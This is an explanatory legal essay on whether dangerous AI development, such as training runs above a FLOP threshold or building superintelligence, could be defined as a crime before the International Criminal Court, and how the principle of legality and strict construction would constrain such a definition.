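# Defining Prohibited AI Development as an International Crime: Legality, Strict Construction and Technical Annexes

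## The International Criminal Court and the proposal to criminalise dangerous AI development

The International Criminal Court is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for the gravest international crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, dates from July 1998 and came into force in July 2002. Under the Statute, the Court can try genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The definitions of these crimes do not mention artificial intelligence, and the Court's prosecutor could not charge someone today merely for building an AI system, however dangerous.

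A few writers have suggested that states should consider making dangerous AI development an international crime, because they think a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone. Such a crime would be hard to define. A court may convict someone only if lawmakers had already defined the crime clearly enough that the accused could have known what was prohibited, but AI systems change so quickly that a definition written this year may fit badly the next.

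### The Court and its four crimes

Article 1 of the Statute gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction "over persons", and Article 25 limits this to natural persons (human beings), so companies and states cannot be defendants. This matters for AI because the largest training projects belong to companies. A prosecutor would have to identify an individual, such as the executive who approved a project or the engineer who ran it, and prove what that person did and knew. Article 1 also makes the Court "complementary" to national courts, which means it acts only where the states concerned are unwilling or unable to deal with a case themselves.

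The four crimes have demanding definitions. Genocide is any of five acts, such as killing members of a group or preventing births within it, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement and torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and the perpetrator must know of the attack. War crimes must be connected to an armed conflict. Aggression is committed by leaders who use their state's armed force against another state in clear breach of the United Nations Charter.

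The 1998 Rome Statute listed aggression among the Court's crimes but postponed defining it, and Article 5(2) barred the Court from trying anyone for it until states agreed on a definition. They agreed on one twelve years later, in 2010, and it took another eight years before a prosecutor could use it.

The Court can already try cases in which AI was the means of committing a crime. A commander who deliberately used an AI system to direct attacks at civilians, for example, could be charged with a war crime. But when a company finishes training a model, there may be no war, no attack on civilians and no victim, in which case the existing definitions of crimes would not cover the model's development.

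Articles 6 to 8 *bis* of the Statute define the crimes. A separate text, the Elements of Crimes, lists the facts that the prosecution must prove for each crime, and judges use it as an aid under Article 9. Article 8(2)(b)(xx), on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, also provides for an annex listing the weapons it bans, but states have never adopted one. Anyone drafting an AI crime would have to decide whether to put the technical detail in the Statute, the Elements of Crimes or an annex.

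Adding a new crime requires an amendment to the Rome Statute, and the amendment binds only the member states that accept it. The United States and China are not members. Companies based in those two countries develop the majority of the most advanced AI models, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

### Training, FLOP and superintelligence

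Most proposals to restrict dangerous AI target training, the process that sets a model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and current models have a very large number of them. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a huge general collection of text and other data. They then use post-training to adapt the model to particular tasks or ways of behaving, for instance by rewarding good answers.

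FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of the arithmetic steps that this takes. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the training total at

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

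Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the number format usual for training. At that rate, one H100 would need some 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, sixteen would need two years, and ten thousand would need a little over a day. Real training runs take longer because they get well below a chip's theoretical maximum. A FLOP threshold appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate the total before they start, and an inspector can check it roughly from the number of chips and the time they ran. But FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

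Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the usual name for AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability, the outcome that worries people most. There is no agreed test for it. Some legal drafts set the threshold at matching human performance across a broad range of tasks, while others set it at being able to destroy humanity.

### Who has suggested an international crime

The most direct suggestion for making dangerous AI development an international crime is a single sentence in a footnote to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model agreement between states published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Under the draft, states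 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a new international agency would monitor AI chips, and each state would use its own law to punish researchers who broke the rules. The draft creates no international court. The footnote, attached to the article on enforcing the research restrictions, says that parties "may wish to explore" extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth".

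The note should not be read as a carefully designed legal proposal. The introduction to the If Anyone Builds It draft concedes that its writers are not well versed in international law, and the note dates the Rome Statute to 1988 instead of 1998. More importantly, the note does not specify what would replace the attack on a civilian population that a crime against humanity currently requires. It is also unclear whom the phrase about the people of Earth would cover. A researcher who works towards ASI in the sincere belief that it will cure diseases would be innocent if "at the expense of" describes what the researcher wants, but guilty if it describes what would in fact happen, and the verdict would then depend on a disputed prediction.

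In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a February 2025 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Oscar Pearce considered how to enforce a global cap on the computing work used in AI training, if states agreed to one. The usual models are bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Pearce argued that this kind of arms control binds governments, whereas private companies and individual researchers do most AI development. The people designing a moratorium should therefore also study the International Criminal Court, in Pearce's view, because it is the leading international institution that enforces obligations on individuals.

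Pearce mostly wanted to borrow the Statute's mechanisms for enforcement and cooperation. Under complementarity, national authorities would have first responsibility for enforcement, and an international body would step in where they fell short. The Statute's rules on cooperation between states would also be useful, because a single breach might involve data centres in one country, developers in another and a parent company in a third. Pearce worried in particular about a company that develops a system unlawfully in one place and profits from it in another, which no single national regulator is well placed to notice.

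The post raised three objections to trying AI developers before such a court. The Court prosecutes individuals, while a cap would naturally apply to corporations. People may reasonably see the Court's four crimes as far more heinous than exceeding a limit on AI development. And Pearce thought it "improbable" that states would find the step politically feasible. The first objection seems to me the least serious, since executives can be tried for decisions they make on a company's behalf. The second is harder to answer, because exceeding a treaty limit without hurting anyone does not look much like extermination. Supporters of the new crime would have to explain why it belongs on the same list.

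An earlier proposal for a crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, avoids the objection that the conduct is too minor for the Court. The argument for it is that neither genocide nor crimes against humanity properly describes such an act, and that states need a dedicated convention soon because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could let many governments or private groups cause extinction on their own.

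The word "intentional" is a problem because it covers a group that sets out to kill everyone, with an engineered virus or with AI, but not a company that trains a risky model in the hope of selling it. The company is the case that most worries advocates of an ASI ban. To reach its staff, drafters would need either to base a version of the crime on recklessness, which would be closer to manslaughter, or to make the forbidden development itself a crime. The second option would depend almost entirely on how the Statute describes that development.

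### Two bills in national parliaments

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom put forward bills to ban superintelligence under national law. Until then, one could treat the proposal to criminalise dangerous AI development as an academic exercise.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward the American bill on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying ASI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who violated or tried to circumvent the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking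 international agreements against ASI.

Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news item by the law firm Pinsent Masons, which adds that bills from individual members very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement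 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined but was open to narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. The Commons considered private members' bills that day but seems not to have reached Sobel's. Six days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for that afternoon as the first in the chamber on the subject.

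Neither bill is law, and neither looks likely to become law soon. They matter here because each would impose a ban that officials and courts would have to apply to real projects, and because the people behind both bills want an international agreement to follow. Wording that a national parliament adopts could well end up in a treaty, and under complementarity national courts would in any case be the first to try most offenders.

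### A fixed line and a moving technology

The report that the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November suggests that Britain is far from having such wording. The first gap the committee found in the country's framework for AI safety was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It concluded that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology. Where it mentioned criminal law, it was referring to people who misuse models to do harm, and such misuse is much easier to define than dangerous development.

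Regulators want flexible rules, but a criminal court has to distrust them. Suppose states had made it an international crime to train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Two years later, better methods produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, so the dangerous project is now lawful. Meanwhile, a team training a harmless medical system has exceeded the limit, and its leader has technically committed a crime. The If Anyone Builds It draft anticipates both problems. It describes its own numbers as guesses, lets officials revise them, and allows exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles. That is sensible in a treaty between states, but a defendant facing prison can fairly ask what the limit was on the day the training run began, who had set it, and how anyone outside the agency was supposed to know.

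Drafters could leave out the number and forbid creating any system capable of destroying humanity. That wording would not go out of date, but a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. If the model meets the definition, the crime is already complete by then.

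## What the principle of legality requires of a criminal definition

A developer who learns too late what a model can do would have to rely on the principle of legality, which requires lawmakers to define a crime clearly in advance. Nearly every legal system accepts some version of this principle, and it binds international courts too. But courts have applied it less strictly than its wording suggests, so critics of an AI crime must show more than that its definition is unclear in some borderline cases.

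### Four demands and the reasons for them

The principle of legality, *nullum crimen, nulla poena sine lege*, means that there can be no crime and no punishment without law. Kreß (2010), in *Nulla poena nullum crimen sine lege*, divides it into four requirements. The law must exist before the act. It must be written down, and not left to custom or to judges. It must be precise enough for people to see what it forbids. Judges may not extend it by analogy to conduct that its words do not cover.

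Suppose a statute contains the 10²⁴ FLOP limit from the earlier example. A court that convicted someone for a training run completed before the statute existed would violate the first demand. A judge who declared reckless AI development a crime without any statute would violate the second. A statute against "irresponsible" training would probably violate the third. The fourth would protect a developer who combined several small models, each trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, into something as dangerous as one large model. Even if a judge thought this defeated the purpose of the law, only the legislature could close the gap.

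The main reason for these rules is to give people fair warning. People can plan their lives only if they know in advance what the state will punish, and criminal punishment is the harshest thing most states do to their own citizens. A second reason is to limit arbitrary power. In 1935 the Nazi government changed the German penal code to let courts punish acts that deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling". Soviet codes of the 1920s let judges punish "socially dangerous acts" by analogy to listed crimes. An undefined ban on "dangerous AI development" would look uncomfortably similar to these laws.

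The third reason is democratic authorship. Enlightenment writers argued that citizens agree to limits on their freedom through their legislature, so the legislature must define crimes and judges must only apply them. Kreß points out that this fits international criminal law badly, because governments make most of it and there is no international legislature. Democratic authorship also does not explain why a legislature may not pass retroactive criminal laws. Fair warning explains that rule well, but not why the law must be written, since people can know a judge-made rule too. An AI crime could satisfy one of these reasons but not another. For instance, if states let a technical agency set the limits, developers might get clear warning of rules that no parliament had voted on.

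Human rights law does not impose all four demands in full. According to Kreß, it allows courts to apply unwritten criminal law, because common law countries and international tribunals have done so. The Rome Statute is stricter and comes close to the principle in its broadest form.

### The Statute and the human rights treaties

Article 22(1) of the Rome Statute, which the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law* reproduces, makes a person responsible only for conduct that was a crime within the Court's jurisdiction "at the time it takes place". Since the Court's crimes are the ones in the Statute, a crime must be defined in writing before the conduct occurs. Article 22(2) requires that the definition be strictly construed and forbids extending it by analogy.

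Under Article 22(3), the rules in Article 22 do not affect whether conduct is criminal under international law independently of the Statute. The absence of an AI crime from the Statute therefore does not prove that dangerous AI development is lawful everywhere. States could ban it in a separate treaty, make it an offence in their own law and try people in their own courts. But Article 22(3) does not allow the Court to try anyone for a crime outside the Statute. There is also no independent international crime of AI development at present. Customary international law comes from what states consistently do because they think the law requires it, and states have no practice of punishing people for training dangerous models.

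Article 22 caused little debate at the Rome conference, according to Grover's *Operationalizing the principle of legality* (2014). Earlier drafts by the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepares texts on international law, had been looser. They covered both crimes under customary law and "treaty crimes", which states create by agreement. For the core customary crimes, it was enough that international law already prohibited the conduct, whatever the accused's national law provided. For treaty crimes, the 1994 draft also required that the treaty applied to the accused's conduct at the time. States left treaty crimes out of the final Statute. An AI crime would be much closer to a treaty crime than to genocide, because it would exist only once states had agreed to create it.

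Article 23 applies the principle to punishment by allowing the Court to punish a convicted person only in accordance with the Statute. Article 77 allows up to 30 years in prison, or life where the extreme gravity of the crime and the person's circumstances justify it, without setting a separate scale for each crime. If states added an AI crime without writing a lower maximum into the Statute, exceeding a training limit would carry the same maximum as genocide, whereas the American bill put forward in September sets a maximum of 20 years. The higher maximum would probably not breach legality, because international law requires only that the penalty be no heavier than the one available when the person acted, a standard that Kreß calls very relaxed.

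Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights state the principle in almost the same words. Both forbid convicting someone of an act that was not an offence under national or international law at the time, and both forbid a heavier penalty than the one that then applied. The Covenant also gives offenders the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced later. Neither treaty allows a state to suspend the principle in an emergency, so a government could not punish past conduct that had been lawful, even if it were convinced that someone was weeks away from building superintelligence.

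Each treaty has a second paragraph that permits punishment for acts that were criminal under general principles of law recognised by the community of nations ("civilised nations" in the Convention). States included it to protect the trials of German and Japanese leaders after the Second World War. Lawyers disagree about what it adds today. On one reading that Kreß discusses, it covers acts that a wide and representative range of national laws already treated as crimes. Even on that reading, it would not help a prosecutor if the new AI offence had no counterpart in most countries.

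Neither treaty mentions certainty, but courts have read it into both because a law that nobody can understand gives no warning of what it prohibits. Article 21(3) of the Rome Statute requires the International Criminal Court to interpret its law consistently with internationally recognised human rights, so human rights rulings on certainty matter there too.

### Accessibility and foreseeability

To decide whether a conviction violates Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the accused could have found the law (accessibility) and could have worked out, with legal advice if necessary, that the act would be a crime (foreseeability).

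*Cantoni v. France* (1996) is the most useful case for prosecutors of technical offences. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptics. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicines, but its general definition of a medicine left many borderline products in doubt, and French courts had disagreed about some of them. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless upheld the conviction. It accepted that laws which use general categories will have grey areas, and held that the precision required depends on the subject of the law and on the number and status of the people it applies to. Professionals are used to being cautious and can be expected to take legal advice. Given the earlier decisions of France's highest criminal court, a good lawyer could have told Cantoni that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

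*Vasiliauskas v. Lithuania* (2015) reached the opposite result, although the conduct was far worse. Vytautas Vasiliauskas, a Soviet security officer, took part in a 1953 operation that killed two Lithuanian partisans. In 2004 a Lithuanian court convicted him of genocide under a national definition that included political groups, which the 1948 Genocide Convention had left out. The European Court of Human Rights held, by nine votes to eight, that he could not have foreseen in 1953 that killing partisans would count as genocide. The conviction failed even though killing is obviously wrong, because the prosecution had chosen the wrong crime. Foreseeability is evidently not a very exact test, since in a similar case in 2019, *Drėlingas v. Lithuania*, the European Court accepted a genocide conviction after Lithuania's Supreme Court had explained more fully why the partisans were an important part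 of the national group.

*Del Río Prada v. Spain* (2013) concerned a new interpretation of an unchanged law. Inés del Río Prada, a member of the Basque armed group ETA, was sentenced to more than 3,000 years in prison, but Spanish law capped the time she could serve at 30. Under existing practice, days earned by working in prison came off the 30 years, and the prison expected to release her in 2008. Spain's Supreme Court then decided in another case that these credits came off each individual sentence instead. Because her sentences totalled thousands of years, the credits no longer shortened her time in prison, and her release date moved to 2017. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 7 because she could not have foreseen the change when she was convicted. An AI offence could raise the same problem if a court or regulator suddenly interpreted an unchanged limit much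 more broadly.

### The Abd-Al-Rahman judgment

The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abd-Al-Rahman* (2021) made these two tests part of the Court's interpretation of Article 22(1). Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman was accused of leading militia attacks on civilians in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. Sudan had not joined the Statute, but the Court had jurisdiction because the UN Security Council had referred the situation in Darfur to it in 2005, after the attacks. The defence argued that a treaty Sudan had never ratified could not have bound Abd-Al-Rahman when the attacks took place.

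The pre-trial judges had thought it enough that the Statute already existed and described the crimes. The appeals judges agreed that this satisfied the wording of Article 22(1), but found that it did not satisfy human rights law. If the conduct takes place in a member state, or the accused is a national of one, the Statute itself gives enough warning. For conduct in a non-member state, judges must also look at the criminal law that applied to the accused at the time and ask whether a reasonable person could have expected to face such charges.

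The judges still rejected Abd-Al-Rahman's challenge. He had spent much of his career as a non-commissioned officer and had commanded the militia in two localities, so they thought he could understand his obligations in war. The Sudanese government had also formally committed in 2002 to protecting civilians. The judges considered that the crimes in the Statute generally reflected customary international law as it stood in 1998, which made prosecution easier to foresee even in a state that had not joined the Statute. They did not decide whether each specific charge met the test, because the defence had only challenged the principle.

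Judge Luz Ibáñez Carranza agreed with the result but thought most of this inquiry was unnecessary. She considered it warning enough that the Statute had been public since 1998 and that Sudan had taken part in the Rome conference and signed the treaty in 2000.

The trial chamber later took the majority's approach. It applied the two tests and also relied on Sudan's criminal and military law, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur*. It convicted Abd-Al-Rahman on 27 counts in October 2025 and sentenced him to 20 years that December, the American Society of International Law reported. The defence had given notice of appeal against the conviction on 6 November, according to the International Criminal Court (2026).

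The majority's approach would make an AI crime much harder to enforce against developers outside the member states. Suppose states added the crime to the Statute, and a company then moved its training to a non-member state whose law allowed it. If the Security Council later referred the situation to the Court, the prosecutor could not rely on the text of the Statute alone. Nor could the prosecutor argue that the new crime merely wrote down existing customary law, which was an important part of the case against Abd-Al-Rahman. On Judge Ibáñez's view, publication of the amendment might be enough. On the majority's view, the prosecutor would need some other criminal law that already applied to the developers, and a national ban would be the obvious candidate. If Congress passed the Sanders bill, for example, American developers would find it hard to argue that they had no warning. (The United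 States could veto a referral of its own territory, so the problem is more likely to arise for companies in smaller countries.)

### Would a vague AI crime breach legality?

Suppose an amendment made it a crime to "develop an AI system that could destroy humanity", without defining any of those words. The argument that a conviction would breach legality runs as follows:

1. A court may convict only if the accused could have worked out at the time, from the definition, any case law and legal advice, that the act was a crime.
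2. This definition does not state how likely the destruction of humanity must be, or what would count as evidence of it.
3. Experts disagree about which systems, if any, pose such a danger, and no court has ever ruled on the question.
4. Before a training run, a developer with a competent lawyer therefore could not work out whether the run was a crime.
5. A conviction would therefore breach the principle of legality.

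The first premise is settled law. The third is true at present, but it confuses uncertainty about what the law prohibits with uncertainty about the facts, and only the first kind matters here. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is clear even to a driver whose speedometer is broken. The driver lacks a fact, and criminal law deals with missing facts mainly through the mental element of a crime. Unless the definition provides otherwise, Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge. A developer who did not know that a model had a forbidden capability would normally be acquitted on that ground, however clear the definition was.

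The second premise is the stronger one, because the word "could" sets no threshold of probability. A one-in-ten chance of human extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance are both possibilities. Even if the developer knew every fact about the system, including the exact probability, the definition would not settle whether building it was a crime. Under Article 32, the developer's mistaken belief that this type of conduct was not a crime would be no defence unless it negated the mental element. So the argument succeeds against this wording, but it would be much weaker against a definition that stated the required level of risk and how to assess it.

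The strongest objection is that the Statute already contains wording at least as open as this. Article 7(1)(k) makes it a crime against humanity to commit "other inhumane acts of a similar character" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury. The drafters included this category because they could not list every cruelty that someone might invent. The Special Court for Sierra Leone accepted in 2008 that forced marriage could fall within it. The International Criminal Court convicted the Ugandan rebel commander Dominic Ongwen of forced marriage on the same basis, and its appeals judges upheld the conviction in 2022. If judges can convict people of forced marriage under a phrase that does not mention marriage, it is hard to see why an AI offence must be more exact.

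National courts have also tolerated broad wording in technical fields. In *Canadian Pacific v. Ontario* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a pollution offence that covered harm to the natural environment "for any use that can be made of it". Kreß observes that international courts are reluctant to find a crime too vague, because rigid laws cannot keep up with changing circumstances. Supporters of a broad AI offence would make the same argument.

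Defenders of the legality argument can reply that "other inhumane acts" is much narrower than it looks. The act must resemble the listed ones in character and cause great suffering or serious injury, and like any crime against humanity it must form part of an attack on civilians. Someone who does all this knows that it is wrong without legal advice. The European Court of Human Rights relied on similar moral knowledge in *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), when it accepted a man's conviction for raping his wife, although English law had traditionally given husbands immunity. The Court thought the change was foreseeable, partly because rape is so plainly degrading.

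Training a model gives no such moral signal. Technicians do much the same work whether the result is a medical system or something dangerous, and many governments encourage that work. Case law would not help the first defendant either, because no published decision would yet explain the crime. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the Strasbourg judges accepted a vague Greek offence of improper religious persuasion largely because published decisions had already explained it.

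Supporters of the AI crime have a good answer to some of this. The people who run the largest training projects are few, expert and well advised by lawyers, and under *Cantoni* a court can expect more of them than of the general public. If a supermarket manager had to find out whether vitamin C was a medicine, the head of an AI company can reasonably be expected to ask whether a billion-dollar training run is legal. Specialists also already have to make difficult predictions under the Statute. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage, so a commander has to weigh two uncertain quantities with no formula for comparing them.

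But the value of legal advice depends on how definite the law is. Cantoni's lawyer could have read decisions of France's highest criminal court, and a commander's lawyer can draw on military manuals and decades of practice. A lawyer advising on the phrase "could destroy humanity" could only warn that prosecution was possible. In both *Cantoni* and *Abd-Al-Rahman*, the judges asked whether the accused could foresee a real risk of liability, and a sufficiently vague law creates some risk for everyone. If that risk alone were enough, a law could pass the foreseeability test because it was vague. The cases make more sense if the risk has to come from something definite, such as earlier decisions or a widely accepted prohibition.

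The specialist argument would therefore work best against a company executive whose project clearly fell within the core of the ban and who had ignored warnings from the company's own experts. It would be weak against a graduate student who published a more efficient training method that someone else used. Drafters could strengthen the argument by listing specific forbidden projects and adding "others of a similar character", as Article 7 does for crimes against humanity. Judges could then compare new projects with those listed, although choosing them would require the technical agreement that is currently missing.

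Even a badly vague crime might remain in the Statute, because the certainty requirement is addressed to the people who write criminal law and the Statute gives the Court no express power to strike out one of its crimes. The judges would more likely read the definition narrowly, perhaps so narrowly that nobody could be convicted under it.

### How strictly would judges apply the principle?

International tribunals have often interpreted the principle of legality in prosecutors' favour. At Nuremberg in 1946, the judges treated it as a principle of justice that did not strictly bind them. They held that leaders who attacked neighbouring countries in defiance of treaties must have known they were doing wrong, and that letting them go unpunished would be unjust. At the equivalent trial in Tokyo, Justice Radhabinod Pal dissented, arguing that aggression had not been a crime when the accused planned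 their wars.

The tribunals of the 1990s accepted that legality bound them but still developed the law considerably. In *Tadić* (1995), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that customary law already recognised war crimes in civil wars, a decision that Kreß describes as a "creative precedent". The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals also wrote the first detailed definitions of rape in international criminal law, after acknowledging that they could find none.

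Beth Van Schaack, an American legal scholar, documented this pattern in *Crimen Sine Lege* (2008) and concluded that international criminal law had failed to implement the principle fully. She did not regard most of the resulting convictions as unfair, because defendants often had warning from their own national law, the laws of war or the obvious wrongness of their acts, and judges could account for any remaining unfairness in the sentence.

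Corsi, in *An Argument for Strict Legality in International Criminal Law*, rejects these substitutes for a clear definition. Corsi argues that a national criminal law warns people only of punishment under that law, and that a rule of war may prohibit something without making it an international crime. Corsi wants judges to insist on law that is prior and certain and not to extend it by analogy, and wants states to write a complete international criminal code. Corsi admits that some people who did terrible things would then go free. Critics find that unacceptable, especially because international criminal law has to deal with evils that states failed to anticipate.

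For an AI crime, the strict view is more persuasive. The looser decisions concerned murder, rape and aggressive war, where it was hard to believe the accused thought their conduct innocent. Corsi's distinction between a prohibition and a crime also applies to the model treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. Governments would know from its training limit what to prevent, but an engineer could still reasonably ask which law made exceeding the limit a crime and what the punishment was.

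In 2004 the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that recruiting child soldiers had already been an international crime before the Rome Statute listed it in 1998. Justice Geoffrey Robertson dissented. In a passage that the International Criminal Court cited in *Abd-Al-Rahman*, he asked whether "competent legal advice" could have told the defendant at the time that the conduct was contrary to international criminal law. A court might ask the same question about an AI company that trained a forbidden model. If the training caused no harm, judges would have little reason to resolve any doubt in the prosecution's favor.

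Kreß thinks it unlikely that a future tribunal would openly put justice above legality, as the Nuremberg judges did, but he is much less sure that judges faced with "atrocities of a new kind" would resist stretching the law. A disaster caused by AI could put judges under that pressure to stretch it.

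## Strict construction and how the Court has applied it

Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute is meant to help judges resist that pressure. It requires them to construe the definition of a crime strictly, not to extend it by analogy, and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. The certainty requirement, by contrast, applies to the people who draft the law. Judges need these rules even when a law is precise. A ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP sets an exact threshold, but a court would still have to decide what counts as training.

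The Court's judges disagree about how much weight to give the commands in Article 22(2), and some have interpreted a crime at length without mentioning the provision.

### Three commands

Strict construction matters most when it is unclear whether a word covers a particular act. Suppose an AI crime covered anyone who "releases" a prohibited model. Publishing the model online would clearly be a release. Giving a copy to one business partner might be, but a judge who reads the crime strictly would not count it.

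The ban on analogy applies when the words of a definition clearly do not cover what the accused did. If the crime is training a forbidden model, a judge may not convict someone who only bought one, even if the judge thinks the buyer is just as dangerous as the developer. Drafters can allow comparison by writing it into the definition, as they did with "other inhumane acts of a similar character". The judges who placed forced marriage in that category could therefore say that they were applying the definition rather than extending it.

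The third command, often called the rule of lenity, applies when the text has two or more distinct meanings. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP "in one year", a training run from November to February might exceed it over twelve months but stay below it in each calendar year. The developer would be entitled to the calendar-year reading because it is the more favourable one. Lenity resolves doubts about the law, while the burden of proof protects the developer when the doubt is about the facts, such as how many chips were running.

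Article 22(2) refers only to "the definition of a crime". In *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute*, the international lawyer William Schabas found that judges had seldom cited it, and then mainly on other questions, such as who counts as a participant in a crime and what the accused must have intended.

The Elements of Crimes, drafted in 2000, repeats the instruction to construe strictly, but only for crimes against humanity. Its introduction to those crimes adds that they require conduct forbidden by generally applicable international law, as recognised by the world's principal legal systems. This requirement would make it difficult to extend crimes against humanity to people who try to build superintelligence, as the If Anyone Builds It draft suggests, because the principal legal systems do not currently forbid the attempt.

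### Why states added the rule

Strict construction entered the Statute late. The International Law Commission's 1994 draft had an article on legality but no rule on how to interpret the definition of a crime. Negotiators added a reference to analogy in August 1996. The words "strictly construed" appeared only in April 1998, two months before the Rome conference, as a suggestion in a footnote. When the conference opened, the chair of the working group on general principles proposed also barring judges from reading a definition to cover conduct "not clearly criminal under it". Within days the working group replaced that phrase with the rule on ambiguity.

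The dropped phrase might have protected defendants better, because it would have required an acquittal whenever the conduct was not clearly criminal. Under the present text, defendants benefit only if judges first find an ambiguity, and judges can disagree about whether one exists.

Schabas argues that states adopted Article 22(2) largely to restrain judges. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had interpreted its statute boldly, above all in *Tadić*, and the governments negotiating in Rome could imagine their own officials as defendants. Schabas points to two other provisions that states reworked after losing patience with that tribunal. In October 1997 its appeals judges ruled that they, not governments, made the final decision on whether a state must hand over sensitive documents. The Rome Statute gave states much more protection for national security information. The same month, the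 appeals judges refused to accept duress as a complete defence to killing innocent people, but the Rome Statute allowed it under certain conditions.

*By Men, Not Gods* (Garibian, 2019) explains how the tribunal's judges justified their freedom in interpreting the law. Their statute had only 34 articles, compared with 128 in the Rome Statute, and contained no rules for its own interpretation. The judges borrowed the rules for interpreting treaties, although their statute was not a treaty, and said they were uncovering a meaning the law already had. On this view, judges never create crimes, so the principle of legality is never at risk. Governments that distrusted this view had good reason to write an explicit rule of interpretation.

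Still, the evidence for Schabas's explanation is circumstantial. The April 1998 footnote gave consistency with human rights as the reason for the rule, and Grover found that the article on legality provoked little debate in Rome. States also kept the most important result of *Tadić*, the extension of war crimes to civil wars. Of the three expansive rulings that Schabas considers incompatible with Article 22(2), two came after the conference, so they cannot have prompted the rule. States probably wanted both to protect defendants and to keep for themselves the power to create crimes. An AI crime would give them a similar motive, because a judge who widened it could restrict a government's own AI projects.

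### Does Article 22(2) outrank a law's purpose?

The Court interprets the Rome Statute under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty on interpreting treaties between states. Judges look at the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They may also consult the negotiating record, mainly to confirm a reading or to settle a meaning that remains unclear. Considering the Statute's purpose tends to favour prosecutors, because the preamble states the parties' determination to end impunity for grave crimes, and almost any broad reading of a crime serves that aim.

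*Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert* (2012) argues that Article 22(2) overrides this method, particularly purposive reading. The opinion accompanied the acquittal of Mathieu Ngudjolo, a Congolese militia leader. Prosecutors had charged him under a theory called indirect co-perpetration, which makes leaders principal offenders if they jointly control organisations whose members commit the crimes. Pre-trial judges had drawn the theory largely from German legal scholarship. Van den Wyngaert thought it went beyond the words of the Statute and doubted that anyone could have known of it beforehand. She noted that the drafters had left out other ways of holding masterminds responsible, such as liability for planning, and argued that judges could not use treaty interpretation to fill what they saw as gaps.

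Eboe-Osuji (2016), in *Reasons of Judge Eboe-Osuji*, took nearly the opposite view when the Court ended its case against William Ruto, then Kenya's deputy president. He reasoned that Article 22(2) is itself part of the Statute, so judges must read it, too, in light of the Statute's purpose. They should first apply every ordinary method of interpretation, including purpose, and turn to lenity only if real doubt remains. He cited English and Canadian courts that treat lenity as a last resort. He also thought judges might sometimes adopt a "strained construction", giving words a less natural meaning, to prevent absurdity or injustice.

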